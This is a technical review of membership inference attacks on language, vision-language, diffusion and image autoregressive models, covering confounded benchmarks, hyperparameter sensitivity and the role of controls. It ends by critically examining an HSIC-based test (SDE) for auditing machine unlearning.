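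Even the choice between Min-K% and Min-K%++ can depend on the model and the length of the text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) compared the two methods on five models. With the shortest texts, Min-K% did better on all five. With the longest, Min-K%++ did better on four, including Pythia-12B (0.635 against 0.595), but worse on OPT-6.7B (0.565 against 0.594). These differences are modest, and accuracy fell much more when researchers changed the test data.

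### Pythia, the Pile and the dates of Wikipedia pages

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia was trained on a public dataset called the Pile. Members came from the Pile's training split and non-members from its test split, so both groups covered the same sources and periods. On the largest model, the AUROC over the whole Pile was 0.513 for the loss test and 0.521 for Min-K%. No attack exceeded 0.6 on any single source except code from GitHub, where Min-K% reached 0.683. Results for GPT-Neo models were similar on most sources.

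Shi and colleagues reported 0.67 for Min-K% on Pythia-2.8B. Duan and colleagues later found 0.512 on the Pile for a Pythia model of the same size, so a change of model family cannot explain the difference.

Shi and colleagues' benchmark, WikiMIA, tests membership inference on Wikipedia pages about events. The members are pages created before 2017, and the non-members are about events after the start of 2023. A page about 2023 contains names and phrases that were rare or absent when developers trained these models, so the models assign its tokens lower probabilities regardless of what they have memorised. Duan and colleagues conclude that differences of this kind between members and non-members probably account for the earlier success of membership inference.

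A low score on a new model can have two causes. If k is wrong for that model, the auditor can recover the lost accuracy by trying other values on texts known to be in or out of its training data. If the original benchmark was confounded, meaning that its members and non-members differed in something besides membership, the original high score did not measure membership, and no value of k will restore it. Tuning k on a confounded benchmark can even do harm, because it selects the value that best separates old text from new. This may have happened with the original 20%, if the validation set had the same date gap as WikiMIA.

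The confounding can affect real verdicts, and it cannot be detected from the score alone. Shi and colleagues also used Min-K% to look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. They set the threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT appeared to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023, which the test separated with an AUROC of 0.88. They then tested 100 books from Books3, a collection that predates 2021, and the test flagged more than half of the excerpts in nearly 90% of the books. GPT-3 may well have trained on these books, but a threshold that separates well-known older books from new ones could flag many older books even if it had not. A suitable negative control would be a set of older books known to be absent from the training data, which is hard to assemble for a closed model.

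Confounding explains the high early scores but not the low scores on matched data. Duan and colleagues attribute the low scores to the fact that developers train large models on an enormous amount of text and go through it about once, so a single document leaves little trace. The attacks became steadily more accurate as models went through the same data more times.

Text outside the training set can also closely resemble text inside it. In the average unseen Wikipedia page, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also occur somewhere in the Pile's training data. When Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in training texts, the attacks classified the edited texts as unseen, often more firmly than texts that were actually unseen. An auditor who tests a slightly edited copy of a training document could therefore wrongly conclude that the document was not used in training.

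### How much k matters on matched data

In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tried three values of k on Llemr, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about patient records. They used 10,000 question-answer pairs from its training split and 10,000 from its held-out split.

| k | AUROC, Min-K% | AUROC, Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
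| 10% | 0.515 | 0.546 |
| 20% | 0.514 | 0.514 |
| 50% | 0.513 | 0.549 |

The low value for Min-K%++ at 20% may be a copying error, since two of its three reported results are identical to those for Min-K% at 20%. With samples of this size, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.004, so changing k had no clear effect on Min-K%.

The plain loss test reached 0.539, better than Min-K% at all three values of k. Min-K% at k = 100% is the loss test, so trying values only up to 50% would have missed the best one, provided both tests scored the same tokens. But even a perfect choice of k would help little, because at a false-positive rate of 1%, none of the tests caught more than 1.6% of the members. Someone using them to check whether a particular patient's record was in the training data would learn almost nothing.

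Tests on newer open models have done somewhat better. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and text quality. To check the matching, they trained a blind classifier, which uses only the words of each text and nothing from the model. Its average AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, so the words alone did not reveal membership.

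The best attacks in *OLMo-Detect*, including the old loss test with the zlib correction, averaged an AUROC of 0.68. Min-K% averaged 0.66 and Min-K%++ 0.56. Results varied a lot with the kind of data. Min-K% scored 0.57 on text from the main pretraining stage and 0.75 on text from mid-training, a later stage that uses selected data. This was mainly because curated maths problems were much easier to detect with all the attacks. An auditor who checked Min-K% on maths problems would overestimate how well it works on web pages. Deliberately mismatching members and non-members changed some AUROCs by as much as 0.42.

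### Reference models and dataset inference

A score near 0.5 could also mean that a low-compute test misses a signal that a better test would find. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility with LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters on web text. Each model trained on a random half of a pool of texts, so about half of the models had trained on any given text.

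LiRA uses these extra models, called reference models, to learn what loss to expect. For a given text, the losses of the models that trained on it form one distribution and the losses of the models that did not form another. If $\ell$ is the loss of the audited model on the text, the score is the ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained on the text})}{p(\ell \mid \text{not trained on the text})}.$$

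Both distributions concern the same text, so how predictable the text is no longer matters. Because members are chosen at random, they also don't differ from non-members in date in a way that an attack could exploit.

With 128 reference models, LiRA did better than guessing, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 when the audited model had trained on its data only once. The AUROC varied with model size in no clear pattern: 0.699 at 85 million parameters, 0.689 at 302 million, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.654 at 604 million. More repetition clearly raised the AUROC, which for a model with 44 million parameters was 0.620 after one pass over a dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it.

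The number of reference models is also a setting, but its effect levels off. Doubling it from 128 to 256 improved the AUROC by only 0.2%. Few outside auditors could run LiRA on a large commercial model, because they would need the developer's data and training recipe and the means to repeat the training many times. Its results still give a rough upper limit for tests that use less compute. If such a test gets an AUROC of 0.9 for single texts on a model that went through its data once, the auditor should first suspect a problem with the test set.

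Auditors can get more out of a weak signal by testing many items together, a method called dataset inference. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, describe the usual procedure. The auditor computes membership scores for a suspect collection and for a collection known to be unseen, and then tests whether the suspect collection has the higher mean:

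$$t = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{suspect}} - \bar{s}_{\text{unseen}}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{suspect}}/n_{\text{suspect}} + v_{\text{unseen}}/n_{\text{unseen}}}},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the scores and $n$ the number of items in each collection.

If a score has an AUROC of 0.54, about the level of the loss test on Llemr, and its values in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the two means are about 0.14 standard deviations apart. With 540 items in each group, the expected $t$ is about 2.33, the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 1% level, so the test would detect the difference about half the time. With four times as many items, it would almost always detect it.

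A confounder, such as a slight difference in date or style between the two collections, also becomes significant with enough items, even if it is too small to matter for a single one. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore require both collections to come from the same distribution, and warn that the test otherwise gives false positives.

### Vision-language models and MaxRényi-K%

A vision-language model such as LLaVA takes an image and text as input and replies in text. An image encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, and a small network called the projector converts them into the form the language model uses for its tokens. The loss test, Min-K% and Min-K%++ all use the probability of the token that actually came next. They cannot score the image positions, because image vectors do not correspond to entries in the vocabulary and so there is no correct next token.

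The model does still compute a probability distribution over its vocabulary at each image position. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, used the spread of that distribution instead. They measured it with the Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$,

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log \sum_j p_j^{\alpha},$$

which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. At $\alpha = 1$, they use the limit of this formula, which is the ordinary Shannon entropy. Their score, MaxRényi-K%, is the average over the K% of positions with the highest entropy. They expected it to be lower for images in the training data.

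The order $\alpha$ controls how much the unlikely tokens count. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.16 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.94 at $\alpha = 1$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the entropy falls to 0.36 and depends only on the largest probability.

The auditor also has to choose which positions to score. Li and colleagues gave the model an image and an instruction to describe it, then fed both back in along with the model's description. They could compute the score on the image, the instruction, the description, or the last two together. Min-K% also runs on the two text parts, but on the description it measures the probability the model assigns to its own output.

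Li and colleagues tested three models on 300 photographs from a training dataset and 300 photographs uploaded to the website Flickr from January 2024 onwards. The best settings differed between the models:

| Model | Best MaxRényi setting | AUROC at that setting | AUROC at LLaVA's best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | α = 1, K = 10%, instruction and description | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| MiniGPT-4 | α = 0.5, K = 100%, instruction | 0.795 | 0.710 |
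| LLaMA Adapter v2 | α = 0.5, K = 100%, instruction and description | 0.697 | 0.565 |

An auditor who tuned the test on LLaVA and copied the setting would lose some accuracy on MiniGPT-4 and about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing on LLaMA Adapter, and neither result would look like an error. Averaging over all positions of the instruction and description with α = 0.5 would be safer, with AUROCs of 0.728, 0.724 and 0.697 on the three models.

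But the best K also depends on the images. In a second dataset, Li and colleagues replaced the new photographs with pictures made by the image generator DALL-E 2, and took the members from a different source. When they scored LLaVA's image positions at α = 0.5, lowering K from 100% to 10% reduced the AUROC from 0.702 to 0.557 on the Flickr set but raised it from 0.421 to 0.622 on the DALL-E set. The model and the test were the same in both cases, so an auditor who tuned K on one set would have chosen the wrong value for the other.

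### Blind classifiers and image benchmarks

Both of these image sets have the same flaw as WikiMIA. The two groups of photographs in the Flickr set are about a decade apart in age, and the DALL-E set pairs real images with synthetic ones. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a small image classifier on half of each set and tested it on the other half. Without access to any vision-language model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.991 on the Flickr set and 0.874 on the DALL-E set, higher than most of the membership tests.

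Zhu and colleagues then rearranged the images into two control sets, one containing only training images and the other containing none. Within each set, the images differed only in their source. A sound membership test should score about 0.5 on both sets, but MaxRényi-K% scored 0.909 on the first and 0.905 on the second. An auditor can build this kind of negative control for almost any model from two collections newer than the model.

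Some scores also changed direction between model families. Zhu and colleagues ran the loss test on the descriptions for the Flickr set. Its AUROC was 0.574 on LLaVA 1.5 but 0.145 on LLaVA-OneVision, a later model, where it ranked members and non-members the wrong way round. An auditor who reused the threshold from LLaVA 1.5 would report members as non-members and vice versa. Reversing the test's direction would raise the AUROC but would not make the test a measure of membership.

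When Zhu and colleagues split training datasets at random, so that members and non-members came from the same distribution, membership inference attacks did only slightly better than guessing. They found auditing more feasible when a developer has fine-tuned a model over several passes, when the auditor has the text that accompanied the image in training, or when the auditor tests a set of images together.

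Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, provide the best evidence that different settings would not have made these tests work. They built a LLaVA-type model from public data only, so they knew which images it had trained on. For each of three training stages, they chose 1,000 members and 1,000 similar non-members. They then tried ten versions of the tests on different parts of the input, with several values of K and α, for a total of 108 combinations. The AUROCs ranged from 0.407 to 0.527. Each has a standard error of about 0.013, so the best of 108 results could reach 0.527 by chance alone.

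The lowest value, 0.407, is too far from 0.5 to be chance. It comes from the stage that trains the projector, where the images were also the least well matched and a classifier using only image features reached 0.583. Reversing the sign of the score would change 0.407 to 0.593, close to the classifier's result, so the remaining difference between the images might explain it. Miyamoto and colleagues tested a single model with 7 billion parameters, and other architectures may leak more.

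Researchers have continued to use the confounded Flickr set. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models*, propose a test that needs no probabilities. It prompts the model to describe an image, and a separate model measures how closely the description matches the image. The test reached an AUROC of 0.821 for LLaVA 1.5 on the Flickr set, but a classifier with no access to LLaVA does better on that set. The test's threshold is the average score of a reference set of unseen images. Roughly half of all unseen images will score above that average, so an auditor who used the threshold as described would wrongly report them as training data.

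*Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) also relies only on generated text and calls research on video-language models immature.

### Diffusion models and the choice of timestep

To train a diffusion model, the developer mixes an image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

and the model learns to predict the noise from $x_t$. The timestep $t$, often between 1 and 1,000, sets how much noise there is. The constant $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. The equivalent of the loss test is the error of this prediction,

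$$\mathcal{L}_t(x) = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction. A smaller error suggests that the image was in the training data.

The auditor must choose $t$. With very little noise, there is almost nothing to remove from any image, and with a lot of noise, almost none of the image is left. Early studies disagreed about the best value. *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) found that intermediate timesteps revealed the most about membership. *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) found that the gap between members and non-members became clearer as $t$ approached zero.

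The second study used a different measure, SecMI, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) explains that SecMI adds noise by a fixed procedure instead of at random, so the auditor knows what the image should look like at steps $t$ and $t-1$. The model takes one step back from $t$, and the score is the distance between its output and the known image at $t-1$. A related attack, PIA, also avoids random noise. It derives a noise pattern for the image and compares it with the noise that the model predicts.

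### Text attacks on models that generate images token by token

Image autoregressive models work much like language models. They represent a picture as a sequence of tokens and predict the tokens in order, given a label such as "dog". In these models, the correct image token at each step is known, so the text tests can be used again. *ICAS* (2025), for example, adapts Min-K% by adding up the log-probabilities of the k% least likely image tokens.

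Kowalczuk and colleagues applied a range of text attacks to eleven such models from three families, called VAR, RAR and MAR. The members were 10,000 training images from the ImageNet dataset, and the non-members were 10,000 images from its validation set. They reported the share of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate, which would be 1% for guessing:

| Model | Best text attack | Adapted attack |
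|---|---|---|
| VAR-d16 (smallest VAR) | 1.62% | 3.05% |
| VAR-d30 (largest VAR) | 16.68% | 94.57% |
| RAR-B (smallest RAR) | 2.36% | 4.30% |
| RAR-XXL (largest RAR) | 14.62% | 49.80% |
| MAR-H (largest MAR) | 2.18% | 3.40% |

The adapted attacks on VAR and RAR use an idea from attacks on diffusion models. VAR and RAR learn to predict images both with and without a label, so the auditor can compare $p(x \mid c)$, the probability given the correct label $c$, with the probability given an empty label. The attacks use the difference in place of the ordinary token probabilities. This step has no setting to tune, and no choice of k in the ordinary Min-K% would have produced the improvement, because the ordinary score does not include this comparison.

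An auditor who ran only the text attacks on VAR-d30 would have scored well above guessing and might have stopped there, despite missing more than 80% of the members. That failure is large enough to change a conclusion about how much the model leaks.

MAR is a mixed case because it generates its tokens with a small diffusion model. Its tokens are continuous values instead of entries in a fixed list, so they don't have the usual token probabilities. Min-K%++ cannot run on MAR, so the problem is obvious. Min-K% can run on the denoising error of each token, but the auditor has to choose a timestep. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that $t = 500$ worked best on MAR, whereas earlier work on full-size diffusion models found the strongest signal at $t = 100$.

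The timestep made little difference on the MAR models. Fixing it at 500 instead of drawing it at random raised the share of members caught on MAR-H from 2.88% to 3.30% and made no difference on the smallest model. Hiding 95% of the tokens, instead of the training average of 86%, helped slightly more. After all the changes, the attack still missed more than 96% of the members.

Dataset inference worked better than single-image tests on the models that leaked little. Kowalczuk and colleagues needed 2,000 images to show that VAR-d16 had trained on a collection when they used the text attacks and the usual procedure, but only 100 when they used their own attacks and a simpler way of combining the scores. For the smallest MAR model, the number fell from 5,000 to 2,000. An auditor with 500 suspect images would have detected VAR-d16's training on them with the second procedure but not the first.

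Kowalczuk and colleagues also recovered training images directly by giving the models the first part of an image's token sequence and letting them complete it. The models produced near-identical copies of training images (698 from VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H) but no copies of validation images. An auditor can use these copies as a positive control, since a membership test that fails on an image the model can reproduce is unlikely to detect weaker memorization. The method recovered no images from smaller versions of these models, so auditors lack this control for the models where the tests are weakest.

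## A kernel dependence test for unlearning, from classifiers to diffusion models

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training data. One reason to do this is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Developers also use unlearning on copyrighted books, poisoned training examples and hazardous knowledge. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) applied their method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

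The surest way to remove data's influence from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data, but this costs too much for a large model. Developers adjust the existing weights instead, and an auditor has to check whether that worked. Researchers often compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the data. An auditor rarely has such a model, because a developer who had paid for retraining would not need unlearning. Other checks can make unlearning look more or less successful than it was. Research published by the UK's AI Security Institute found that some evaluations reteach the model the missing information during the test, and that results vary a lot between tasks.

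In *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed a test that needs no retrained model and, unlike most membership attacks, evaluates a whole set of items at once. Its main setting is the kernel width. They chose a rule for the width on small image classifiers and later applied it to a diffusion model.

### HSIC and the Gaussian kernel

The test uses the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. HSIC can detect relationships of any shape, unlike ordinary correlation. Suppose an ice-cream seller records the temperature and the sales on each of $m$ days. If days with similar temperatures also tend to have similar sales, HSIC is high.

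To calculate it, the seller makes two tables with $m$ rows and $m$ columns. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between the temperatures on days $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij}$ is the similarity between the sales on those days. The usual measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}.$$

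The matrix $H$ subtracts the row and column averages from each table, and the trace adds up the products of matching entries.

With unlimited data and a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent. With limited data it comes out slightly above zero even for independent quantities, so a test needs a baseline. *Adaptive Test of Independence Based on HSIC Measures* (Albert, Laurent and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual one. The seller shuffles the sales figures among the days, which breaks any link with temperature, then recalculates HSIC, and repeats this many times. If the original value is higher than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones, the seller concludes that sales depend on temperature.

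The most common rule for choosing the kernel's width $\sigma$, or bandwidth, is the median heuristic, which bases $\sigma$ on the median distance between pairs of data points. *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* (2026) sets $\sigma$ equal to the median distance itself, while Shkabrii and colleagues set $2\sigma^2$ equal to the median squared distance, which makes $\sigma$ about 29% smaller. Two points at the median distance apart have a similarity of 0.61 under the first version and 0.37 under the second.

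Another rule sets $\sigma = \sqrt{\dim}$, where $\dim$ is the number of values in each data point, regardless of how far apart the points are. If every value varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the typical distance between two points would be $\sqrt{2\dim}$ and their similarity would be 0.37, which is reasonable. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the similarity would be 0.99, and with a standard deviation of 3 it would be about 0.0001. Using $\sqrt{\dim}$ on a model's activations therefore assumes they have a particular size, but activation sizes differ between models.

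### Split-half Dependence Evaluation

Zhang and colleagues call their test Split-half Dependence Evaluation (SDE). The auditor starts with a set of items that the model was supposed to forget, say 1,000 images, and two reference sets of the same size. One reference set contains images that are still in the training data, and the other contains images that were never in it. The auditor then does the following for each of the three sets:

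1. Run the images through the model and save the activations at one layer, usually the one before the output.
2. Split the set into two halves of 500.
3. Shuffle the second half, pair its images with those in the first half, and compute HSIC between the two lists of activations. Repeat this 200 times.

Each set now has a distribution of 200 scores. The auditor measures the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

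$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q),$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when they do not overlap. If the scores of the forgotten set are closer to those of the unseen set than to those of the training set, the unlearning counts as successful.

Zhang and colleagues reason that training on a group of images leaves a shared trace in the weights, which makes the activations of those images depend on one another. Images the model never trained on leave no trace, so their activations should be independent. The test needs no labels or extra training, but someone has to set aside the reference sets.

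To measure the test's accuracy, Zhang and colleagues trained models without a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. They then drew sets of images from the removed and remaining data and checked whether the test could identify where each set came from. Because the removed images are a random sample, the two groups do not have the differences in date or source that spoiled several membership benchmarks.

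They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of sets called in-training that were) and recall (the share of in-training sets that the test found). A perfect test scores 1.0. If half the sets are in-training, random guessing scores about 0.5 and calling every set in-training scores 0.67, so a value in the 0.6s is hard to interpret without further evidence.

### The bandwidth rule on other layers and on a diffusion model

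Zhang and colleagues trained two classifiers, ResNet-18 and a simpler network called AllCNN, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes). They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. For each combination, they tried 20 values of $\sigma$ at the layer before the output. Very small values gave poor or unstable results. As $\sigma$ increased, F1 rose quickly and levelled off, and it could fall again when $\sigma$ was too large. The $\sqrt{\dim}$ rule usually gave a value in the good range and did better than the median heuristic, so they made it the default.

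The rule already needed an exception at the next layer of the same networks. A classifier's output has one value per class, so $\sqrt{\dim}$ is about 3 for ten classes. Zhang and colleagues judged this too small and set $\sigma$ to 128 by hand, without saying how they chose that number.

| Activation | Length | $\sqrt{\dim}$ | $\sigma$ used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllCNN, layer before the output | 192 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
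| ResNet-18, layer before the output | 512 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| Output for 10 classes | 10 | 3.2 | 128 |
| Output for 200 classes | 200 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Encoder of the diffusion model | 16,384 | 128 | 1 to 16,384 |

The kernel was thus nine times as wide for the 10-class output as for the 200-class output. An auditor with a 30-class model would have to guess whether to use the rule or the exception.

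For the diffusion model, Zhang and colleagues retrained EDM, an image generator, without half of its data. They took activations from the encoder, the part of the network that compresses the noisy image, and tried kernel widths $\sigma$ from 1 to 16,384. F1 rose steeply until $\sigma$ reached about 100. At 128, the value given by the rule, F1 was about 0.8 on all three datasets. Other widths gave more than 0.9 on AFHQv2 (animal faces) and FFHQ (human faces). On CIFAR-10, F1 slowly declined as $\sigma$ grew further.

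The default therefore made the test somewhat less accurate on the diffusion model, but not useless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simple rules may not carry over to every setting. They could detect the loss because they had retrained the model and knew the right answers. An auditor who applied the default to someone else's diffusion model could not compute F1, and the verdict would not show that accuracy had dropped.

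The best evidence on language models comes from Shkabrii and colleagues, who used HSIC differently, during unlearning itself. They trained the model to reduce the dependence between its activations and the next token of the text to be forgotten. On Llama-3.2-1B, the median heuristic gave a $\sigma$ of about 100. When they fixed $\sigma$ at 1, 5 or 10 instead, the model forgot almost nothing. At those widths, each activation was similar only to itself under the kernel, and HSIC stayed within 15% of its starting value regardless of training.

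A very narrow kernel can thus make HSIC nearly constant on a language model. Shkabrii and colleagues, who were not auditing, noticed this because the unlearning failed. It would be harder to spot in an audit.

### Less power on AllCNN

The architecture of the classifier affected the results more than the move to a diffusion model did. These are the F1 scores with 10% of the training data removed:

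| Dataset and model | 400 images | 1,000 images | 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, AllCNN | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, the test's F1 was 0.95 for ResNet-18 and 0.66 for AllCNN. With 2,000 images, F1 for AllCNN rose to 0.82, so the test still works on AllCNN but has less power. An auditor could make up for much of the loss with larger sets, if enough forgotten images were available.

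The amount of training matters too. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, F1 was 0.69 after about 10 of a planned 100 passes over the data and 0.95 after about 80. Developers of large language models often make only about one pass, so a good bandwidth might not be enough to make SDE work on these models. Zhang and colleagues did not test any language models.

### The missing bar

Zhang and colleagues also tried the test on earlier layers. F1 generally fell at layers closer to the input, although on ResNet-18 the last of the four intermediate layers still gave an F1 above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They report a result only if the training reference set scores significantly higher than the unseen reference set, which shows that the test can tell apart two sets whose status is known. One model failed this check at the second intermediate layer, so their chart has no bar for it there.

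This check is a positive control, and it revealed a failure that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But the paper's pseudocode omits the check and just returns which reference set is closer, so an auditor who implemented it as printed would have got a normal-looking answer at that layer.

Passing the check is only weak evidence that the test works, because the 200 scores for each reference set all come from shuffling the same images, yet the significance test treats them as independent observations. More shuffles would make a small difference between the two sets look more significant without adding any data. A better control would draw many sets of known status and count how often the test classifies them correctly.

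### What the shuffled score measures

In the ice-cream example, each temperature belongs with the sales on the same day, but in SDE the 17th image in the first half has no natural partner in the second half. The procedure also shuffles the second half before every calculation, so all 200 scores come from random pairings. In a standard HSIC test, the auditor would use these scores as the baseline for an unshuffled value, but SDE has no unshuffled value.

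The average of the shuffled scores follows from the HSIC formula, although Zhang and colleagues do not derive it. Let each half have $m$ images. Let $\kappa_1$ be the average kernel value between distinct images in the first half, and $\kappa_2$ the same for the second half. Averaging over all orders of the second half makes the diagonal entries of $HLH$ equal to one another, and likewise the off-diagonal entries. Every row still sums to zero, and the only matrices with these properties are multiples of $H$. The average is therefore

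$$\mathbb{E}[HLH] = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(HLH)}{m-1}\,H.$$

Since the similarity of an image with itself is 1, $\operatorname{tr}(HKH) = (m-1)(1-\kappa_1)$ and $\operatorname{tr}(HLH) = (m-1)(1-\kappa_2)$. Putting these into the formula for HSIC gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{HSIC}] = \frac{(1-\kappa_1)(1-\kappa_2)}{m-1}.$$

The average score measures how spread out the activations are, so it is high when the images within each half lie far apart relative to $\sigma$.

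With 1,000 images, $m = 500$, and for the layer before the output of ResNet-18 the rule gives $\sigma^2 = 512$. For simplicity, this example assumes that all pairs of images are the same distance apart. If that distance is 10, then $\kappa = e^{-100/1024} = 0.907$ and the average score is 0.0000173. Increasing the distance by 5%, to 10.5, raises the score by about 20%, to 0.0000209. If the distance is 100, $\kappa$ is already close to zero and the average score is 0.0020. The same 5% increase then raises the score by only 0.007%, which would be too small to distinguish from the variation between shuffles.

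This sensitivity could explain why the 10-class output needed a wider kernel. At a distance of 10, a 5% increase in distance raises the average score by 0.5% with $\sigma = 3.2$ and by more than 20% with $\sigma = 128$. The sensitivity also fits the steep rise and long plateau on the diffusion model. Once $\sigma$ is much larger than the distances, $1-\kappa$ is roughly proportional to the squared distance, and a 5% increase in distance raises the score by about 22% however wide the kernel is. The average score alone does not explain the decline on CIFAR-10 at large widths.

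The same calculation suggests that the $\sqrt{\dim}$ rule would work badly on Llama-3.2-1B, the language model Shkabrii and colleagues used. Their $\sigma$ of about 100 implies a typical distance of about 141. The model's activations have 2,048 values, so the rule gives a $\sigma$ of about 45. A 5% rise in distance would lift the average score by 12% with their $\sigma$ and by 0.6% with the rule's, and neither setting would produce an error message.

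### Dependence or spread

The result for the average is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' explanation. SDE never compares an image in one half with an image in the other, since the table $K$ contains only similarities within the first half and $L$ only similarities within the second. The whole distribution of shuffled scores depends only on these two tables.

Their mathematical argument for dependence has a gap at the same point. They split the relationship between the halves into four terms, one of which contains only the trace left by the set under test. Three of the terms are zero because the two halves are independent draws once the model is fixed. Zhang and colleagues keep the fourth term and conclude that HSIC must be positive for training data. But the fourth term has the same form as the others, so the same reasoning makes it zero.

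As support, they also trained a small network on 10,000 artificial data points, always grouping the same points into the same batches of 64. Points from the same batch had higher scores than points from different batches, and the gap grew during training. This shows that the score responds to how the network was trained, but not that dependence between the halves is the cause, because a difference in spread would have the same effect.

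The accuracy results don't rely on the explanation. On models retrained without a random part of their data, SDE often told removed images from remaining ones, and did so better than two standard measures of the difference between distributions. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images and 10% of the data removed, SDE had an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.89 for the Wasserstein distance and 0.70 for the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), another kernel method. A plausible reason is that a classifier is more confident about images it trained on, which pushes the activations of different classes further apart. SDE would then be a membership test for groups of images, based on the spread of their activations.

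The distinction matters when an auditor applies the test to unlearned models. Zhang and colleagues tried four unlearning methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. For each method, they classified 100 sets of forgotten images and also 100 control sets of known status:

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten images | Forgotten sets judged unseen | F1 on control sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 93.3% | 94% | 0.95 |
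| Random-label | 98.6% | 83% | 0.91 |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 52% | 0.86 |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 54% | 0.59 |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 4% | 0.90 |

A membership attack had the same success rate on the Unroll model as on the retrained one, which suggested that the unlearning had worked. But SDE classified nearly all the forgotten sets as training data. This result is credible because SDE scored well on the control sets, and the high accuracy on the forgotten images also supports it.

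For Sparsity, the control sets show that the test could barely distinguish training images from unseen ones. The 54% is close to chance and is little evidence about unlearning. Zhang and colleagues remark that control sets are not required in practice, but without them an auditor could easily mistake 54% for partial success.

Random-label scores best of the four methods, and the test classifies 83% of its forgotten sets as unseen. But the model still classifies 98.6% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 93.3% for a model that never saw them. Some influence of those images probably remains, even though their activations now resemble those of unseen images. If the test measures spread, a developer could also pass it by training the model to adjust the spread of the forgotten images without removing what it learned from them.

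### Testing many bandwidths

No kernel width set as a fixed multiple of the median distance is safe for every problem. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) measured the power of an MMD test (the share of real differences it detects) on simple two-dimensional data with 150 samples. Power was 90% at 0.3 times the median, 33% at the median and 4% at twice the median. But *Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects* (2026) found that wider kernels had more power in an experiment with images of handwritten digits, though they also raised more false alarms. With 2,000 samples, every width worked well in that experiment.

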